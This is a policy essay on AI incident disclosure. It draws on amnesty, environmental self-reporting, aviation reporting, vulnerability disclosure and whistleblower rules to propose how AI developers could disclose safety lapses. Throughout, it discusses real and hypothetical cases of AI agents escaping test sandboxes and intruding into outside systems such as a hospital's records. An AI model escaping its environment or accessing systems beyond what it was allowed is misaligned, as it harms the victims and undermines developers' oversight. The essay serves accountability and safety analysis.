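In August 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected an attempt by former presidents Mbeki and Jacob Zuma to remove Khampepe from the inquiry, according to Thamm's *Ex-presidents fail in bid to remove Sisi Khampepe as head* (2026). Many witnesses have yet to testify. SAnews' *Khampepe Commission term extended* (2026) reports that a third extension gives the inquiry until 31 March 2027 to finish its work and until 31 May, nearly 30 years after the amnesty deadline, to submit its final report.

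### What makes an amnesty seem fair

The political scientist James Gibson tested public attitudes to the bargain in a survey experiment, published in 2002 as *Truth, Justice, and Reconciliation*. He gave a representative sample of South Africans a short story about a man who receives amnesty for a political crime. He randomly varied whether the victims' families had a chance to speak at the hearing, received an apology or received compensation. Each of these made people more likely to consider the amnesty fair, and compensation had the largest effect.

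The survey respondents judged a fictional case, and most had not lost a relative to political violence. Real victims disagreed widely. The committee's reflections describe some who embraced applicants and others who opposed amnesty in principle or believed that applicants were still hiding things. Many said only that they now understood what had happened. Still, Gibson's result suggests that compensation mattered most to the public, and South Africa neglected it, giving victims a prompt hearing but making them wait for compensation.

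### A commission that could not offer amnesty

Argentina took a different approach after military rule ended in 1983. Its National Commission on the Disappearance of Persons could neither grant amnesty nor force anyone to testify. It relied mainly on testimony from survivors and relatives, and it inspected buildings the military had used as secret prisons. Within a year it had documented 8,960 disappearances and about 340 detention centres. Prosecutors used its evidence in the 1985 trial of nine former military leaders, and the court convicted five of them.

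Very few members of the security forces cooperated with Argentina's commission. It could show that someone had vanished, and often where the military had held them, but families usually did not learn who had killed their relative or where the body was. South Africa's hearings were better at supplying these details, while Argentina's commission helped convict senior leaders. The comparison suggests that amnesty helps most when only the perpetrators know what happened, though the two countries differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect. If the victim of an AI developer's safety failure has good network logs, outsiders can prove the intrusion without a confession, but they may still need the developer to explain why its safeguards failed.

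### What an AI scheme could borrow

An AI scheme could use the South African rule that applicants must describe particular acts. A developer that accepted responsibility for "any shortcomings in our testing" without describing any, as the 27 ANC leaders did, should not get amnesty. The developer in the hospital case would have to identify the model and the test, say which employees knew about the intrusion and when, and disclose any logs it had deleted.

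But judging each incident separately would let that developer confess the hospital intrusion and hide a worse one. Requiring developers to disclose every serious lapse in a defined set of test runs would make this harder. The exception for incidents that applicants could not yet recall would also be useful. With such an exception, Anthropic might have kept its protection for the fourth intrusion, but only if its July report had warned that the search could have missed incidents.

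The hospital should be able to question the developer's account, as Jacobs did with Benzien's. Its staff might know that the intrusion lasted longer than the developer admits, or reached other records. The questioning could be held in private, to protect patients' data and avoid publishing security flaws. The authority would first have to tell the hospital about the intrusion.

Other parts of the model depend on South Africa's circumstances. The political-objective test has no equivalent in AI, so a bar on deliberate lapses would have to replace it. The Constitutional Court also relied on an explicit promise in the interim constitution and on the danger that the transition to democracy would collapse. No AI developer can offer a country anything comparable, so cancelling victims' private claims would be much harder to justify.

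An AI amnesty would have far fewer applicants. South Africa's committee had to process thousands of applications about killings, robberies and riots, many from prisoners without lawyers. There are only a few frontier developers, and they can afford good lawyers, so an AI authority could examine each application closely. It would need technical staff, because one developer may hold hundreds of millions of transcripts.

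South Africa's amnesty also dealt with individuals, many of whom were already in prison or feared it. A company cannot go to prison and would judge the offer mainly by its financial effect. In South Africa, the person who confessed received the amnesty, which also ended their employer's liability for that act. In an AI scheme, the company would normally apply, using what its engineers know. Unless the amnesty also covered those engineers, they would have a reason to withhold information from their employer.

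## Self-reporting without punishment in environmental law and aviation

Two US regulators have standing policies of leniency toward companies or individuals that report themselves, whereas South Africa's amnesty covered a fixed period and then closed. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and fix their own violations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) waives penalties for pilots and other aviation workers who report their mistakes to NASA, which normally removes their names before passing anything on.

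### Why a company may prefer not to look

In the 1990s, the brewer Coors audited its plant in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. After Coors disclosed this, the state sought more than $1m in fines. According to *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002), the state would never have known about the emissions without the company's audit. The paper adds that finding a violation can make exposure more likely, because an unhappy employee may report it or a court may order the company to hand over its audit records.

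Suppose the developer in the hospital case has not yet discovered the intrusion. It thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its old transcripts contain a lapse with $100m at stake, and searching them would cost $1m. If it never searches, and a lapse has a 20 percent chance of being detected anyway, its expected loss is 0.3 × 0.2 × $100m, or $6m. If it searches, reports any lapse it finds and gets no leniency, its expected loss is $1m + 0.3 × $100m, or $31m.

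If an amnesty cut the cost of confessing to $18m, a developer that already knew about a lapse would confess, because silence would cost it $20m on average. But a developer that didn't know would still avoid looking, because searching, and confessing if it found a lapse, would cost it $6.4m on average, more than not searching. Searching pays only if confessing costs less than about $16.7m. An amnesty therefore has to be more generous to uncover unknown lapses than to get known ones disclosed, unless the law also punishes developers for failing to search.

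### The EPA's nine conditions

An EPA penalty normally has two parts. One recovers what the company gained by breaking the law, for example by delaying the purchase of pollution controls. The other, which the agency calls "gravity-based", punishes the violation. Under *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000), a revision of a 1995 policy, EPA waives the whole punitive part for a company that meets nine conditions.

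1. It found the violation systematically, through an audit or a compliance programme.
2. It found it voluntarily, and not through monitoring that a law, permit or settlement required.
3. It disclosed the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, or sooner if the law required.
4. It did so before a regulator, whistleblower or plaintiff had found the violation or was about to.
5. It corrected the violation, normally within 60 days, and repaired any harm.
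6. It agreed to take steps to prevent a recurrence.
7. The same or a closely related violation had not occurred at that facility in the past three years, or as part of a pattern across the company's facilities in the past five.
8. The violation caused no serious actual harm, posed no imminent and substantial danger, and did not breach an order or settlement.
9. The company cooperated with the agency.

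A company that meets every condition except the first gets 75 percent off the punitive part of the penalty instead of 100 percent, which rewards companies for searching for violations. Suppose a $10m penalty consists of $9m in punishment and $1m in recovered gains. A company that found the violation through an audit pays $1m, while one that came across it by chance pays $3.25m. If the chance of detection is 20 percent, a company that stays silent pays $2m on average, so only the company that ran the audit saves money by reporting itself.

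The agency can still recover what a company gained by breaking the law, even if the company meets all nine conditions, though it may waive a small amount. Otherwise a company could profit by breaking the law for a while and then confessing. Under a similar rule, an AI developer that didn't isolate its test machines would have to repay what it saved. But if skipping that work also let it release a model a month before its rivals, the gain could be much larger and very hard to calculate.

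Companies that meet conditions two to nine can also expect the EPA not to recommend criminal charges against them, unless senior managers took part in the violation or were wilfully blind to it. Individuals remain liable, and the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The whole policy is guidance, so a company cannot enforce it in court.

Several of the policy's details would be useful in an AI scheme. The 21 days start when any officer, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation may have occurred. This makes clear whose knowledge counts as the company's, and executives gain less from avoiding bad news. Under such a rule, the disclosure period for any lapse revealed by the problematic behaviour at OpenAI could have started when the team saw that behaviour in late May. EPA (2021) also lets companies say that they "may have" broken the law,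 so they can apply without admitting a violation.

The second condition applies only to how the company found the violation, so a company that had a legal duty to report it can still qualify. This would avoid a conflict with laws such as SB 53. But if a government later required developers to search their transcripts, lapses found in that search would no longer count as voluntary discoveries. An AI scheme would need to keep some benefit for disclosing them.

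The EPA also promises not to request audit reports routinely or use them to start investigations, but it opposes state laws that keep the reports secret in court. People harmed by a violation may need the report to learn what caused it and how far the damage spread, and the hospital would need the same information.

### What companies disclosed

The EPA reports that nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations to it between 1995 and 2020. In fewer than a dozen cases, the agency refused leniency because of serious harm or danger. It may have applied this exclusion narrowly, or companies with serious violations may have rarely come forward.

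Pfaff and colleagues compared disclosures from 1994 to 1999 with violations the agency found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the violations disclosed under the policy, but 17 percent of those found through enforcement. The telephone company GTE accounted for 511 violations by failing to tell authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites.

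The proposed fines were also smaller for disclosed violations, averaging $5,674 per violation before any discount, against $17,800 for violations handled in the agency's own proceedings and $527,236 for those it took to court. Fines are an imperfect measure of danger. A missing chemical inventory, for example, can matter a great deal to firefighters. But disclosed violations usually had lower fines even when Pfaff and colleagues compared violations of the same law.

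One explanation is that the EPA still recovers what a company gained by breaking the rules, even when it waives the punitive part of the penalty. If that part is a share x of the total penalty and the probability of detection is p, a full waiver makes confessing cheaper on average than staying silent only when x is greater than 1 − p. At a detection probability of 0.2, the punitive part must be more than 80 percent of the penalty. A company saves little by failing to file a form, so nearly all of that penalty is punitive, but it can save a lot by running a factory without proper pollution controls, and it would have to hand over that money even if it confessed.

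The conditions also exclude some serious cases. Companies often detect illegal emissions and discharges through monitoring that the law requires, and violations found this way do not qualify under the second condition. The small share of emissions cases is therefore weaker evidence of concealment than it first appears. An AI scheme with similar rules could still receive hundreds of disclosures about late forms and very few about dangerous lapses.

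### Who disclosed, and whether they improved

Studies disagree about whether enforcement encourages disclosure. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, cite earlier research, including their own, that linked disclosure to more frequent inspections and enforcement actions. *Corporate self policing and the environment* found no such link when it compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that had not used it but had been caught breaking the law. That comparison may hide an effect, because inspections had probably exposed many of the companies in the second group. The study did find that large companies were more likely to use the policy, and that they mostly reported minor violations.

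Toffel and Short tested whether facilities behaved better after disclosing violations. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed with others in the same industry that had the same recent record of inspections, violations and enforcement. Among facilities that had to report toxic releases, the expected number of accidental releases fell by 20 percent after disclosure relative to the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year, compared with an average of 1.7 before disclosure.

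The improvement was concentrated among facilities with clean records, where releases fell by 23 percent. The 7 percent fall at facilities with recent violations could easily have been chance. The published version, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short 2011), also reports better legal compliance among facilities that disclosed. The matching makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot rule out that some managers had already decided to improve and disclosed their old violations as part of that effort.

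Regulators responded with 17 percent fewer inspections at the facilities that had disclosed. Again, the change was concentrated among those with clean records. Fewer inspections save public money, but too few would weaken the incentive to disclose. A December 2025 EPA memo raises a similar concern. Fish and Walkley (2026), in *Client Notice EPA Memorandum*, say the memo puts compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement. Companies that expect fewer penalties have less to gain from a policy that waives them.

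The EPA offers better terms to companies that buy a facility and find violations left by the previous owner. They can avoid penalties for economic gains made before the purchase, and can get leniency for disclosing some kinds of violation that would not qualify if an existing owner disclosed them. Like Khosrowshahi at Uber, a new owner has less reason to protect whoever caused the problem. An AI scheme could offer similar terms to a company that buys a developer and searches its old records.

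### How pilots report to NASA

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. The crew reported the near miss through a company safety programme, and United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

The FAA set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Few people used it, because they were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which had aviation expertise but no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began operating in 1976.

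A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude can send NASA a report of what happened. NASA stamps the part of the form with the pilot's name and returns that part as a receipt. Analysts read the report, may call the pilot with questions, and remove identifying details before adding it to a public database. They can alert the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer to a hazard, but they cannot order anyone to fix it.

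If the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, it can still record it. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and
- the pilot can prove that they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

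FAA rules bar the agency from using a report sent to NASA as evidence in itself, unless the report concerns an accident or crime. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names attached.

A company that applies for an ordinary amnesty makes its losses certain, but a pilot who reports to NASA loses almost nothing if the FAA never finds out. Because the report protects the pilot if the FAA does find out, it is worth sending even when the chance of discovery is very small. Pilots also have a reason to notice their mistakes, since a pilot who should have been aware of one gets no extra time to report it.

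NASA has received about two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year recently. The reports are useful for discovering hazards but poor for estimating how common they are. Pilots have the most reason to report an error when they think a controller has noticed it, so the database probably overrepresents visible mistakes. An increase in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or only that more pilots know about the waiver. NASA also cannot verify most accounts.

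### When an airline confesses to its regulator

Airlines can use a separate FAA programme, which is closer to an amnesty for AI developers because the regulator knows which airline is reporting. The airline must report an inadvertent violation promptly and before the FAA learns of it, stop the violation immediately, and agree on a lasting fix. In return, the FAA closes the case without a fine.

Self-reporting without punishment went wrong at Southwest Airlines. In March 2007, the airline told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then flew them on about 1,450 flights over eight days, with the knowledge and permission of an FAA supervisor. After two FAA inspectors exposed the arrangement, the agency proposed a $10.2m fine, and Southwest settled for $7.5m in 2009.

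The disclosure had reached an official who could ground the aircraft, but he had become too close to the airline. An AI authority should not let the official who works with a developer daily decide alone whether it has met the conditions. The authority should also check that the danger has ended before granting any benefit. The EPA relies heavily on companies to certify that they meet its conditions, and checks the certification when it decides enforcement action is warranted. That may be reasonable for thousands of missing forms, but it would be a weak check on a developer that says it has secured its test machines.

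### Who could receive reports about AI

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary reporting hub for AI, based partly on the aviation system. The hub would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards and does not punish companies. People filing reports could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The estimated cost is $10m to $25m a year.

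NIST has the expertise, but its independence is less secure than NASA's. It belongs to the Commerce Department, and under the FRONTIER Act the commerce secretary could suspend a dangerous model. The proposal would also let the hub's staff share incidents with the Justice Department and the FTC, while taking steps to limit retribution against companies that volunteered them. A developer's lawyer would probably want a firm rule barring both agencies from using the report against the company.

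A nonprofit evaluator such as METR would be more independent of regulators but less independent of developers, since it relies on them for access to their models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) call for strong standards to document and limit conflicts of interest in incident reporting. A court could also order a private recipient to hand over its files. Congress could reduce both problems by funding an independent office outside the Commerce Department and giving use protection to the reports it receives.

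NASA's approach does not fit the hospital case. If the developer reported the intrusion confidentially and the report protected it only from the $10m fine, its expected loss would fall from $20m to 0.2 × $90m, or $18m. The developer would have a reason to report, but the hospital would never learn that it needed to replace its passwords. Confidential reports are better suited to near misses and lapses that stayed inside the company. Anyone whose systems a model entered should hear about it.

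*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) recommends mandatory reporting for a narrow set of severe events and voluntary reporting for less serious ones, because broad or vague duties could discourage reporting or flood the system with poor data. The proposal covers AI systems already in use, so it would need to be extended to failures during testing. The mandatory group would also have to be defined by more than the size of the harm, since an intrusion that did little damage would still belong there if the victim needed a warning.

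### Whether a handful of developers can be anonymous

Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who filed it because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a few frontier developers, and the details that make a report useful can identify the company. Suppose seven companies train frontier models, and a report describes an agent escaping from a test that an outside laboratory was running. If only two of the seven used such a laboratory that month, a reader who knows which two has an even chance of guessing the company. A journalist who knows which model was being tested could identify the company from that alone.

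The recipient could publish only the technical cause, or wait until several developers had reported similar failures. But waiting can delay warnings to victims. OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to search. If OpenAI's failure had appeared only in an anonymous summary three months later, Anthropic's victims might have waited until autumn for a warning.

It would be faster to send the technical cause privately to every developer at once, without an account of the incident. For example, the message could be an instruction to check whether a particular tool lets test machines reach the internet. Croxton and colleagues suggest giving earlier or fuller access to other reports to organisations that report incidents. This would also give developers a reason to take part. Rivals might still work out who had reported the problem, but the public and most potential plaintiffs would have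 less information.

When a report can't be kept anonymous, companies have to rely more on use protection, which limits how the report can be used against them. It applies even if everyone knows who wrote the report, but it does nothing for the company's reputation.

Individual engineers are easier to keep anonymous than their employers, since a large developer has thousands of staff. But the aviation waiver would offer them little, because they have no government licence to lose, as pilots do, and are more likely to fear being fired. Only the employer, or a law that binds the employer, can remove that fear.

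### Telling an accident from a reckless choice

The aviation waiver covers only "inadvertent" violations. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), an airline captain had landed at the wrong airport in Wyoming, reported the mistake to NASA, and claimed the waiver. A federal appeals court refused it, reasoning that someone who spills coffee by turning suddenly has acted inadvertently, but someone who chooses to put the cup on the edge of the table has not, even if they never meant it to fall. Similarly, a pilot who misreads an instrument qualifies for the waiver, but one who chooses not to check it does not.

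In the hospital case, the test would protect a developer whose isolation software had a flaw nobody knew about, but not one that deliberately skipped checking whether its test machines could reach the internet. If engineers had warned that the machines were exposed and a manager had gone ahead to meet a deadline, the lapse would be reckless.

But a strict version of this test could exclude almost every AI lapse, because most failures follow from some purposeful choice. Developers deliberately give models dangerous abilities to test them, and they decide how much monitoring to pay for. A fairer test would exclude a lapse only if the company knew about the particular danger, or deliberately avoided learning about it, and went ahead without reasonable precautions. OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face breach would be a hard case, since the answer depends on who understood the warnings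 and what those people had the power to stop.

Someone would have to answer that question from documents, such as risk assessments, internal warnings, approvals for the test and any departure from the company's own safety rules. A company that kept no such records should not benefit from their absence. The EPA's rule against repeat violations is a simpler check because it does not depend on anyone's state of mind. A developer whose agents escape once through an unknown flaw may have had an accident, but the developer should not get a second waiver if they escape through the same flaw a year later.

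## Coordinated disclosure of flaws found by outside researchers

Pilots, factory owners and cartel members report their own conduct, but in software security the person who reports a flaw is often an outsider. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the outsider reports the flaw privately to the software's maker and publishes it after a fix or a deadline. This protects the outsider from legal action and gives the maker time to repair the flaw, but it does not forgive the maker for having shipped it.

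### From discovery to publication

Suppose a researcher discovers on 1 March that the hospital's records software lets outsiders read staff passwords. The researcher asks for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that acts as a go-between for people who find flaws and the makers of the affected software. The process CERT/CC describes runs roughly as follows.

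1. The researcher sends CERT/CC a private report.
2. Analysts check whether the flaw is real and decide whether to take the case. They may decline a valid report if the flaw is minor or they are short of time.
3. CERT/CC contacts the maker and plans a publication date, typically 45 days after its first attempt. If it writes on 1 March, that is 15 April.
4. The maker develops and tests a fix and, if possible, gives it privately to companies that build the software into their own products. If the maker never replies, CERT/CC tries to warn those companies itself.
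5. One or two weeks before publication, the maker and the researcher get a draft of the public notice to comment on.
6. CERT/CC publishes the notice, which explains the flaw and how to fix it or limit the damage.

CERT/CC introduced the 45-day deadline for publishing flaws in October 2000, and it applies even if no fix exists (CERT/CC, 2000). Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the group will probably publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, and later if the fix requires changing a shared technical standard. CERT/CC argues that a shorter deadline would not help, because large organisations already find 45 days difficult. But if nobody publishes flaws responsibly, researchers often feel they have to publish them themselves to force the maker to act.

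Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If the maker fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix. A maker that commits to a fix within 14 days after the deadline gets the extra time it needs, but the team still publishes by day 120 (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team's *90+30 policy* shortens the deadline to seven days for flaws that attackers are already using.

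| Situation | CERT/CC publishes | Project Zero publishes the details |
|---|---|---|
| No fix by the deadline | Day 45 | Day 90 |
| Fix before the deadline | On the planned date, typically day 45 | 30 days after the fix |
| Fix promised soon after the deadline | On a date open to negotiation | By day 120, if the fix arrives within 14 days |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Probably before day 45 | Day 7 if there is no fix, with up to 3 days' grace |

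If Project Zero had reported the hospital flaw on 1 March, the maker would have had until 30 May to fix it. If the maker had fixed it on 10 May, Project Zero would have published the details on 9 June.

Project Zero also publishes in stages. Since July 2025 it has announced, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which company received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline expires. Willis (2025) explains that these announcements let companies that use the product know to expect a fix, without giving attackers any technical details.

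### Whether deadlines speed up repairs

Google (2015) reported that software makers had fixed 154 flaws found by its Project Zero team, 85 percent of them within 90 days. Among the 73 flaws both reported and fixed since 1 October 2014, the figure was 95 percent. Google concluded that deadlines appeared to be working. But both figures leave out flaws that had not yet been fixed. This inflates the second figure most, because it covers less than five months and many slow repairs had not had time to be counted.

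Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, a public log, allows a fairer count because it also lists overdue flaws. By 3 November 2026, the 90-day deadline had passed for 46 of the flaws reported that year. Makers had fixed 37 (80 percent) in time and three late. Six remained unfixed, and five of those were in Google's own Android and Pixel products, including three that Project Zero had reported in March.

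Most makers meet the deadline. The figures cannot show how long they would have taken without one, and some repairs were so quick that the deadline probably made no difference. For example, the volunteers behind FreeType, a font library, fixed one flaw on the day they received the report.

### What protects the finder

A researcher who tests someone else's computer may violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the hacking law that prosecutors might also use against a developer whose agents escape. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. That policy applies only to federal prosecutors, and companies can still sue, so some publish safe harbors, which are promises not to take legal action against researchers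 who follow their rules.

Disclosure rules have to distinguish security research from theft. Anthropic's policy, as CyberScoop describes it, allows researchers to take only the steps needed to prove that a flaw exists, and prohibits copying or deleting data. Researchers must also notify the company before they publish. The hackers who broke into Uber in 2016 would have violated these rules, even though their agreement with the company described the theft as security research.

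### Protection for companies that share threat information

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyberattacks with each other or the government. It covers "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a computer that is attacking a network, and defences against attacks. According to Lawfare, the protections include exemptions from antitrust enforcement and public-records requests, and liability protection for actions that comply with the statute. The Act also restricts how regulators can use what companies share (Mayer Brown, 2025), so US law already contains a kind of use protection.

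In the hospital case, the Act might let the developer warn other companies about the weakness that its model exploited. But the Act's protection would cover only the warning, so the hospital could still sue over the intrusion.

Congress has repeatedly let this protection expire. The Act's original ten-year term ended in autumn 2025, and companies had no protection for six weeks. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the Act lapsed again at the end of January 2026 and that Congress restored it in early February. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that a law approved on 2 September then moved the expiry date to 11 December. It also reports that a White House task force has discussed how to get infrastructure operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences.

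The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the Act for ten years, but the Senate version would not. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long renewal to limit a federal cybersecurity agency that he accuses of threatening free speech. On 7 December, four days before the Act was due to expire, Senate leaders were preparing a large year-end package that might include the defense bill. House leaders reportedly preferred a separate funding bill (Rosenberg, 2026, *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown*). The Act could therefore lapse for a third time since autumn 2025.

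A temporary amnesty law would carry a similar risk. A developer cannot take back a confession when the law expires, so its protection should explicitly continue for anyone who has already applied.

### Extending the practice to AI

In an open letter of March 2024, more than 350 researchers and campaigners asked for a safe harbor for outsiders who evaluate AI systems. At the time, leading companies' terms of service prohibited much safety research, according to *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024). A company could ban a researcher who demonstrated a flaw, which would end the work because outsiders usually need an account to test a model. The letter did not itself give researchers any protection, and Klyman and colleagues asked Congress to act. They reported that several companies would not change their policies until the government made them.

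HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying outsiders to find flaws, introduced a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorised research, and to support researchers if someone else pursues a claim. HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. HackerOne's framework covers research on AI safety and unintended behaviour. Adopters can display a banner on their HackerOne profiles, but CyberScoop names no company that has done so.

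Even a researcher with legal protection may not know where to send a report. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and the forms ranged from seven fields to 53. The study found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, although the same trick can often work on several companies' models. A researcher who wants to warn all of them may have to fill in a different form for each.

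FLARE-AI, the study's reporting system, lets someone who finds a flaw write one report and choose which developers, security agencies and databases receive it. It accepts reports of any kind of flaw or incident except those involving child sexual abuse material, which it directs people to report to the proper authorities. Only six fields are required. The designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several organisations have committed to connecting their own systems to FLARE-AI. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. Longpre and colleagues leave the system's effect on the number of reports to future research.

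FLARE-AI gives finders no legal protection. It also does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, so a developer could not rely on it to meet a legal reporting duty.

### Why outsiders miss most internal lapses

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a released model, but only the developer and its partners can see a private test or a training run. Outside researchers exposed only one of the 11 cases from 2026 listed earlier, the agents' posts on the German wiki, which were on a public site. Even the victims that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed the intrusions. An engineer with access to the transcripts could have reported such a case, but would need protection from an employer rather than from a software maker's lawyers.

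Flaw reports leave out much of what a developer would have to disclose to receive amnesty. A maker can repair a hospital's records software without revealing when its engineers first learned of the flaw or which manager ignored their warnings. Those facts matter for deciding whether a developer was reckless and whether others are likely to repeat its mistake.

An outsider's report also changes the developer's decision. In the hospital example, silence is cheap because the probability of detection is only 0.2. If an outsider had the evidence and had set a date to publish it, the probability would be close to 1 and silence would cost about $100m. Waiving the $10m fine alone would then make confession cheaper, at $90m.

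But under a rule like the EPA's, a developer would get no leniency at that point, because someone else had already found the violation. A scheme could offer late applicants half the waiver, and confessing would still cost them $5m less than staying silent. Developers whose lapses nobody had found would gain little by waiting for this offer, since it would lower the average cost of staying silent only from $20m to $19m.

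### What an amnesty could borrow

A publication deadline would help most. On a fixed day, the authority could publish what the applicant had disclosed, even if the investigation was unfinished. OpenAI's framework has no such deadline for complex cases. A 45-day deadline would have ended Google's silence about Gemini's intrusions sooner.

If a lapse leaves someone in danger, Project Zero's seven-day rule is a better model. Anthropic worked at about that speed in July, but it later blamed the errors in its report on haste. The seven-day deadline should therefore apply to a warning and a short notice, and the analysis of the cause could follow.

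The deadline would be harder to enforce than one in software, where the researcher can publish the flaw if the maker stalls. An authority waiting for a developer's account may know almost nothing worth publishing, so it would need another threat, such as cancelling the developer's marker.

An AI amnesty scheme would also benefit from a neutral coordinator like CERT/CC, which can warn many affected companies at once and has no power to fine a maker. The coordinator could warn victims and send the technical cause to other developers, while a separate authority decided whether the applicant deserved amnesty. CERT/CC publishes a maker's statement even when it disagrees with the maker. Similarly, the AI coordinator could publish the hospital's account of the intrusion next to the developer's.

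Staged publication is harder to transfer to an amnesty. An authority could copy Project Zero by announcing within a week that a named developer had applied, and when its full account was due. Willis defends early notices partly because software flaws no longer surprise or alarm people. An AI agent breaking into a hospital still would, so an early notice with no explanation could lose the developer customers before it could show that it had fixed the problem. Fear of that might keep it from applying. When it accepts an application, the authority could instead set three dates: the first for telling victims, the second for sending the technical cause to other developers, and the third for naming the company in public.

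## Whistleblower protection and rewards

An engineer who has read the transcripts of the hospital intrusion can report it to a regulator even if the developer stays silent. The engineer may never do so, but if executives think that someone might, concealment becomes riskier for them and an amnesty more attractive.

### How insiders change the company's decision

Suppose the hospital example's detection probability of 0.2 covers only discovery by outsiders, because the developer's employees are too frightened to speak. Ten of them know about the intrusion. A new law protects them from retaliation, and each then has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. The intrusion stays hidden only if outsiders miss it and all ten employees keep quiet, which has a probability of about 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48.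 The detection probability therefore rises to about 0.52.

That is enough to change the developer's decision. If the fine is waived, the developer and its victims can agree on a payment only when p is above 0.375. At 0.2 the developer would stay silent, but at 0.52 it would pay the victims up to $37m, more than the roughly $31m they could expect if it stayed silent.

The developer could respond by telling fewer people. If only three employees knew, p would be about 0.31, which is too low for a deal.

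Real employees also influence one another. A colleague's dismissal could silence all ten, while a colleague who reports safely could encourage the rest.

### Evidence on who reports and what follows

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees had exposed 17 percent of them, auditors 10 percent and the SEC 7 percent. The same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds of corporate frauds stay hidden.

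In health care, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries. People who report fraud against government health programmes can claim a share of the money recovered, so the gap suggests that rewards encourage reporting, though health-care staff may also find fraud easier to see. Of the employees who exposed fraud and whose names became public, 82 percent said that their company had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties.

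Whistleblowing may also improve a company's later conduct. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies that had faced employee complaints with similar companies that had not. Misreporting and aggressive tax avoidance fell at the companies that had faced complaints, and the improvement lasted at least two years. Employees may complain when conduct is at its worst, so some of this improvement might have happened anyway.

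*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment on financial rewards. Participants in the role of employees could report a manager whose fraud helped the company but harmed the public. Money made them significantly more likely to report, and did not substantially weaken their desire for social approval. Fewer participants reported when other people could judge the whistleblower but knew little about the harm. Employees at AI developers may be discouraged in the same way, since few outsiders can tell how serious a failed test was.

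### Four ways to help insiders speak

The most basic protection is a ban on retaliation, but an employee may struggle to prove why an employer acted. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI says the firing was unrelated to her objections. Some laws help employees in such disputes by shifting the burden of proof. In California, an employee has to show that reporting contributed to the punishment, and the employer must then prove that it would have done the same without the report.

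A confidential channel lowers the risk of retaliation. The SEC accepts anonymous reports through a lawyer, and whistleblowers have to identify themselves only before collecting a reward.

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects if their information leads to a successful case with more than $1m in sanctions. The Justice Department runs a similar pilot programme that pays up to 30 percent of the first $100m a company forfeits, according to Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*. Rewards set this way would offer whistleblowers little under California's SB 53, which caps penalties at $1m per violation, so a case with one violation would never pass the SEC's threshold.

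Governments can also limit confidentiality agreements. An SEC rule prohibits companies from using these agreements, or threats to enforce them, to stop people from contacting the agency about possible securities violations. The rule doesn't cover warnings about dangerous AI systems unless the warnings also concern what a company told investors.

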